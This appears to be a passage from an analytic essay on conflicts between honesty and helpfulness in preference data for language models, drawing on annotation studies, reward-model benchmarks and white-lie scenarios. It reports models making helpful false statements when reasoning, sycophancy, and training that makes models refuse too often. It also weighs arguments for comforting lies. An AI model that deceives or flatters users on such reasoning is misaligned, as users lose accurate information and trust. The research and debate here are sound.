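Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with divided labels. Without the quality labels, a mean-and-deviation model did about as well as a standard one. With labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small reward model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a standard reward model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it did slightly worse than the standard model (58.2% versus 59.3%).

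These results provide little evidence about whether the new model represents people's disagreements. The quality labels came from language models and other reward models, not from groups of people, so the predicted spread may partly reflect how hard some responses are for those models to score. The standard model also didn't receive the extra labels, which could explain much of the gain. A fairer test would collect the coarse labels from many people and check whether the predicted spread matches the spread among new judges.

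### Predicting individual judges

Some researchers go further and predict how each annotator would label an item. Xu and Jurgens describe two main designs. The first uses a mostly shared network with a separate output for each annotator. The second learns a short numerical profile of each annotator, and it works better when there are thousands of annotators with few labels each.

In the broadest test so far, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 methods on 46 English datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as politeness or hatefulness. The methods predicted a person's ratings less accurately the more that person disagreed with others. On a 100-point scale, each standard deviation of extra disagreement added about 250 to the average squared error, which would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 25.

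This would be a problem for perspectivism if the unusual annotators hold stable minority views, since a majority vote already ignores those people. But someone who labels at random also often disagrees with others and is impossible to predict. Lowmanstone and colleagues didn't separate the two groups, which would require having each person label the same items more than once. Their annotators also rated single texts rather than choosing between responses.

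They found no significant link between how many items a person had labelled and how well the methods predicted that person. This doesn't show that a few labels are enough, because the study compared different people rather than varying the amount of data for each person. Sparse data is a serious obstacle to estimating how a judge weighs honesty against helpfulness. At UltraFeedback's conflict rate of 18%, a judge who labels 50 pairs meets about nine conflicts. If that judge sides with honesty in six of them, the 95% confidence interval for their rate of siding with honesty runs from about 30% to 93%.

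Grouping judges by age, sex or country would give more data per group than per judge, but Xu and Jurgens warn that group membership often predicts individual labels poorly and that models based on it can rely on stereotypes. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want better predictions should focus on guidelines that increase agreement. That would probably make judges' labels easier to predict, but if Aroyo and Welty are right about precise guidelines, some of the improvement would come from judges no longer saying what they think.

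In the HateXplain study, keeping workers' disagreement in the labels didn't make models more accurate, but it made them less confident in some of their mistakes. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model on majority labels, one on the share of workers who chose each label, and one with a separate output for each worker. All three were right on at least 80% of the posts where workers agreed. On disputed posts, accuracy was 57.9% with majority labels, 57.7% with shares and 54.5% with separate outputs. When the models were wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, their average confidence was 71% with majority labels, 65% with shares and 50% with separate outputs.

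The accuracy comparison is unfair to the model with separate outputs, because the researchers averaged its outputs into one prediction and scored that against a single label, so correctly predicting the minority's labels couldn't raise its score. The drop in confidence is more relevant to preference data, because a reward model that is unsure about a divisive pair pushes the assistant less strongly towards the majority's choice.

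### When a model has to give one answer

A practical objection is that an assistant can't send a user the whole distribution of opinion, because it has to either promise relief from migraines or not. Xu, Santosh and Plank reply that courts have the same problem and solve it by issuing one binding ruling and publishing the dissenting opinions. A developer could train on one decision per pair and publish the individual labels and reasons beside it. That wouldn't change how the assistant behaves, but people who disagreed with a decision could see what the developer had overruled, and the developer could revisit the decision later.

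An assistant can also give different users different answers. It could ask someone with migraines whether they want a plan to try tonight or a summary of the trials, and it would then need to know what each kind of user finds helpful. But if it learned honesty from users' preferences too, a user who likes reassurance would get promises that the evidence doesn't support. Helpfulness and honesty therefore need separate labels even in a personalised system, so that a user's preferences can change the length, detail and order of the advice but not how strong the assistant says the evidence is.

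## Which conflicts remain when the judges agree?

If four people independently report the same conflict in a pair of responses, random error probably isn't the cause. MultiPref contains such pairs, but the published sample is tiny and doesn't show how many of them involve truthfulness. Examining particular situations is more informative. In most of them, an honest response can give users nearly everything a dishonest one would, and they mainly lose something they would have liked to hear. The exceptions are cases where a false belief itself benefits the user, or where the truth takes more words or attention than the user can spare.

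### When four raters report the same conflict

Pan and colleagues used one rater's labels to choose 700 MultiPref pairs, including 300 conflicts. They then looked for pairs on which all four raters gave the same verdict (A, B or equal) on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness:

| One rater's verdict | Pairs sampled | All four raters agree on every criterion | Agreed pairs where raters chose opposite responses overall |
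|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 300 | 23 | 7 |
| One response dominates | 200 | 23 | 0 |
| Equal on every criterion | 200 | 27 | 0 |

Conflicts make up 23 of the 73 agreed pairs only because the researchers sampled so many of them. If a typical rater sees a conflict in 7% of comparisons, the upper estimate given earlier, and these 300 are typical, all four raters would agree on a conflict in roughly one comparison in 200.

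Random error is very unlikely to explain the 23 unanimous conflicts. Suppose a pair contains no conflict, but each rater independently has a 10% chance of reporting the same false one. Once one rater has reported it, the chance that the other three also will is one in a thousand, so 300 such pairs would produce an average of 0.3 unanimous conflicts. The raters could still share an error, since all four may have believed the same confidently stated falsehood.

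In seven of the 23 pairs, raters disagreed about which response was better overall. In four of those seven, raters who made opposite choices gave the same strength of preference on each criterion, so they apparently saw the same trade-off and settled it differently. With only 23 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of pairs with overall disagreement runs from about 13% to 53%.

The more serious problem is that Pan and colleagues don't break the 23 conflicts down by criterion. Some or all may set helpfulness against harmlessness, as when one response answers a dangerous question and the other refuses. The pairs show that people can agree they face a trade-off, but not that honesty is part of it. Counting conflicts by criterion across all 10,461 MultiPref comparisons would show whether it is.

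Language models' scores often showed no conflict in these pairs. When GPT-6.1-sol scored the 23 pairs in both orders, it picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements, each time because one response dominated the other on the model's scores. Three smaller open models picked a winner in 54% to 86% of their valid judgements. Either the models missed real conflicts or four people made the same mistake, and nobody has checked the responses to find out which.

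### Useful inaccuracies

Someone who asks the time at 3:14 will often hear "quarter past three". Liu and colleagues cite research showing that people round the time in casual conversation but give it exactly to someone who is setting a watch. The rounded time is just as useful to the casual listener, and adding "about" would make it true. Likewise, a teacher can simplify an idea and tell students that it is simplified. Honesty and helpfulness still conflict only if the qualification makes the answer less useful, for example if "usually" makes someone hesitate over an emergency instruction.

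The mushroom game that Liu and colleagues used, in which a guide advises tourists, shows how a falsehood can do better than the truth. A statement scores 1 for honesty if it is true and −1 if it is false. Its helpfulness is the average value of the mushroom the tourist then picks. The guide's overall utility is

$$U = \lambda\,U_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\lambda)\,U_{\text{honest}}$$

so a guide with $\lambda = 0$ cares only about truth and one with $\lambda = 1$ only about the tourist's choice. The tourist picks each mushroom with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is what they believe it is worth and $\beta$ is how reliably they act on that belief.

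Suppose one of three mushrooms has spots and is worth 1, and the other two are worth nothing. If $\beta$ is 1, a tourist picks the spotted mushroom 58% of the time after hearing that spots are worth 1, and 79% of the time after hearing that they are worth 2. The exaggeration helps because the tourist doesn't reliably act on the truth. With a high enough $\beta$, the tourist would nearly always pick the spotted mushroom either way. A guide who could say "take the spotted one" would also have no need to exaggerate.

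In an earlier study, human participants whose only alternative was silence became more willing to say something false the more helpful it was. Under neutral instructions, GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning step by step, refused to make even very helpful false statements. It behaved more like the participants after the researchers told it to focus on helpfulness. In versions of the task about houses and restaurant meals, the GPT models put almost all the weight on honesty unless they reasoned first.

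Liu and colleagues tested two models before and after preference training, and the training didn't make them trade honesty for helpfulness. When the models had 30 statements to choose from, both became more truthful and more helpful. When they had to choose between one statement and silence, both favoured helpfulness before the training and were more balanced afterwards. This is only weak evidence that preference data contain little trade-off between honesty and helpfulness, because models follow instructions badly before such training, and a general improvement could hide a small loss on one objective.

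Step-by-step reasoning, however, moved most models towards helpfulness. The table shows the fitted value of $\lambda$ when models could choose from 30 statements:

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 2 Chat | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
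| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.35 |

When they reasoned, most of the models made more false statements, and far more of their false statements helped the tourist. These falsehoods were unnecessary because the game always offered a statement that was both true and helpful. All seven models are long out of date.

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect in newer models. It tested six open models on dilemmas in which honesty costs money. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models favoured the honest option in about 80% of cases when they answered immediately, and tended to favour it less as the cost rose. They were more likely to choose honesty when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

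In these dilemmas, honesty conflicts with the user's interest, because no response gets the user both the raise and a clear conscience. But the person deceived would be the manager. An assistant can advise the user to keep quiet while being completely honest with the user, so the dilemmas don't test whether honest answers are less helpful. The two studies' findings about reasoning may also differ because of who benefits from the deception. A false tip about mushrooms benefits the person who hears it, while silence about the teammate benefits the person who stays silent. The studies also used different models, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

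Many of the dishonest recommendations were also unstable. When Yuan and colleagues reworded a dilemma or sampled another answer, dishonest recommendations reversed much more often than honest ones. Some of this difference would appear with any minority answer. A model that chose honesty at random 80% of the time would, on a second attempt, reverse 80% of its dishonest answers and only 20% of its honest ones.

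### Unwelcome feedback

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a test in which somebody bakes a bad cake and asks how it tasted. The speaker has a real opinion of between one and five stars and must choose from eight phrases: four descriptions and their negations. In the original study with people, those who wanted to be both informative and kind often used indirect phrases, such as calling a one-star cake "not amazing".

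Murthy and colleagues take this to mean that people look for words that serve both goals. But "not amazing" is a compromise, at least for a listener who takes it literally. Suppose "terrible" fits only a one-star cake, while "not amazing" fits one to four stars equally well. A baker who hears "terrible" knows the rating, but one who hears "not amazing" gives one star a probability of only 25%. A baker who knows that people soften criticism will guess lower and recover some of the lost information.

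The speaker has to make this compromise because the test allows only a short list of phrases. Outside the test, the speaker could say that the flavour was good but the middle was raw, and suggest ten more minutes in the oven. That is more informative than "terrible" and probably kinder. The baker may still have hoped for praise, so the speaker loses some approval by being honest, but the criticism helps the baker make a better cake. A judge who marks the criticism down as unhelpful makes the mistake that causes much sycophancy.

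Criticism that comes too late to use is harder to defend in this way. Someone about to give a speech can't rewrite it, and hearing that it is dull might make them deliver it badly. A friend can truthfully praise the opening and leave the rest for later. But if the speaker asks directly whether the whole speech is good, an honest answer may weaken the confidence they need to give it.

Murthy and colleagues also estimated how much weight models gave to informing the listener and to making them feel good. They fitted a measure of the balance a speaker wants to project, from 0 (only kindness) to 1 (only information). Among models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the reasoning versions scored about 0.2 higher than the others. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models in the expected direction, but more sharply than they shifted people.

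Preference data had an effect too. The researchers trained two small open models on either UltraFeedback or Anthropic HH. The models gave more weight to information after training on UltraFeedback and more weight to the listener's feelings after training on Anthropic HH. The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset. The datasets differ in their judges, prompts and responses, so the result doesn't show that UltraFeedback's honesty scores caused the difference.

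### Admitting ignorance

A model can be honest about its uncertainty without answering only "I don't know", which seems to be the clearest case of honesty making an answer less helpful. Suppose a model is 40% sure that a film came out in 1987. It could say "possibly 1987, but I'm not sure, so check the credits". This gives the user the same guess as a flat "1987" and also indicates how far to trust it. The user can accept the guess in a casual conversation and check it before printing it in a book. The model's ignorance makes its answer less helpful, but being honest about that ignorance reduces the helpfulness very little.

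Leaving out the warning that a guess may be wrong serves the user better only if the warning would lead them to reject a correct answer, or if they have no time to read it. The guess without a warning may still win more approval, since people tend to rate assertive answers more highly. If the model has no useful guess, "I don't know" is its best answer. A judge who knows the right answer might call a lucky guess more helpful, but the model could not have predicted that the guess would be right.

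Training can create a conflict between honesty and helpfulness by teaching models to refuse too often. *Conflict-Aware Adaptive Alignment for LLM Hallucination Mitigation* (ICML 2026), a paper on this problem, reports that truthfulness and helpfulness are consistent in most samples and conflict in a small subset. According to the paper, earlier methods assumed that the two either always conflict or always support each other. Its training method detects the conflicts and adjusts how strongly it trains on them. In tests on UltraFeedback and several hallucination benchmarks, this improved truthfulness while keeping a favourable balance with helpfulness.

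This kind of split makes sense. A model that knows the capital of France can give an answer that is both truthful and helpful, but if it knows nothing about an obscure politician, an invented biography may look more helpful than admitting ignorance. The finding also fits UltraFeedback's 18% conflict rate. But some of those conflicts may come from how UltraFeedback scores hedges and "I don't know", and a method that adapts to conflicting samples would adapt to those too, so better results after training don't show that the conflicts were real.

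*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) instead ranks responses by honesty or harmlessness first and uses helpfulness only to break ties, yet reports gains on both objectives.

### Comforting falsehoods

White lies are the best candidates for a real conflict, because the person who hears one may benefit and never act on the false belief. *TactfulToM* (2025), a test of whether language models understand white lies, sorts the lies by motive: avoiding an awkward social situation, protecting someone's imagination, soothing someone, building someone's confidence, or hiding a mistake. The case for lying is strongest for the middle three, because the first and last also benefit the liar.

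Suppose a user's dog has died of an illness that a vet could have treated earlier, and the user asks whether they could have done anything differently. "No, nothing" would be comforting but false. An assistant could truthfully say that the signs are much easier to recognise in hindsight and that the user's grief reflects how much they cared. This answer gives much of the same comfort, and the user can still learn what the signs were, which could save their next dog.

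The user might go on to ask whether the dog would have lived if they had gone to the vet on Monday. If the answer is yes, the assistant can't offer the same relief without lying, and refusing to answer would probably reveal the truth. Knowing has no obvious practical benefit for a user who will never own another pet. Honesty would reduce the user's peace of mind, not just their approval of the assistant. But the user also has an interest in not being deceived, which some people value highly and others would gladly give up in that moment.

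### If helpfulness includes honesty

Some people deny that honesty and helpfulness can conflict, because deceiving someone isn't really helping them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes a related argument about training, that "helpfulness without truth-tracking produces polite liars" and that developers should reward a model for saying "I don't know" when it lacks grounds for confidence. Even if that is right, honesty and helpfulness could still occasionally conflict. Ruling out conflict altogether requires the premises that a response is helpful only to the extent that it serves the user's interests, and that deception never serves those interests better than the best honest response would.

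The first premise resolves cases where honesty only lowers approval, such as the criticism of the cake. The rest of the argument depends on the second premise, which is usually true because people who act on false beliefs tend to make worse decisions. But the tourist who hears an exaggeration picks better mushrooms, and if magnesium works only for people who keep taking it, a false promise could prevent migraines.

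One defence of the second premise is that users who learn that an assistant lies for their own good will stop trusting its reassurance in later conversations, and perhaps its factual claims. This is a strong reason for a general rule against lying. But a particular lie might still have helped a particular user, so the defence explains why that user should accept a loss but doesn't show that the user loses nothing.

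Another defence counts deception as a harm in itself, because people want true beliefs for their own sake. Askell and colleagues meant something similar when they called such conflicts superficial. But this defence works only if the harm outweighs the benefit of every useful lie, and a grieving dog owner could reasonably deny that it does in their case. Even if the harm is always greater, someone still has to weigh truth against comfort when scoring helpfulness, and people who read the dataset can't see that judgement.

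The argument also doesn't explain most of the recorded conflicts. It is about the best honest response, but a judge sees two particular responses, and the honest one may be short or evasive. So conflicts could be common in a dataset even if both premises were true.

### A developer's rules on white lies

Developers have to decide these cases because their models have to answer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, sums up the aim as being "exceptionally helpful while also being honest". A passage on grief, reproduced in the post *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, recommends the kind of answer described for the dog owner. Claude should avoid deception but may choose what to emphasise and how to frame it compassionately. According to the same passage, Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather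 than dishonestly diplomatic", and giving deliberately vague answers to placate people violates honesty.

Under that standard, Claude shouldn't tell a soothing lie. Even calling a one-star cake "not amazing" would be questionable if Claude chose the phrase because it was vague. Claude can be tactful in choosing which true things to mention, but it shouldn't use tact to hide its opinion from someone who has asked for it.

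These rules are stricter than ordinary morality. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi says he follows a similar code, with exceptions for games and harmless jokes, but accepts that "many good people tell white lies more liberally". Such people might well prefer the soothing lie when judging a preference pair, even if they read both responses correctly.

Part of Anthropic's reasoning, which Zvi quotes, is that Claude's position and influence in society differ from an individual person's. A model that told white lies would tell a great many people things it didn't believe, while a friend's white lie affects only one person. This can justify the rule against white lies even if some users would be better off with the lie. A judge who applies the rule will choose the honest reply for the dog owner, but can still record that the lie would have been more comforting.
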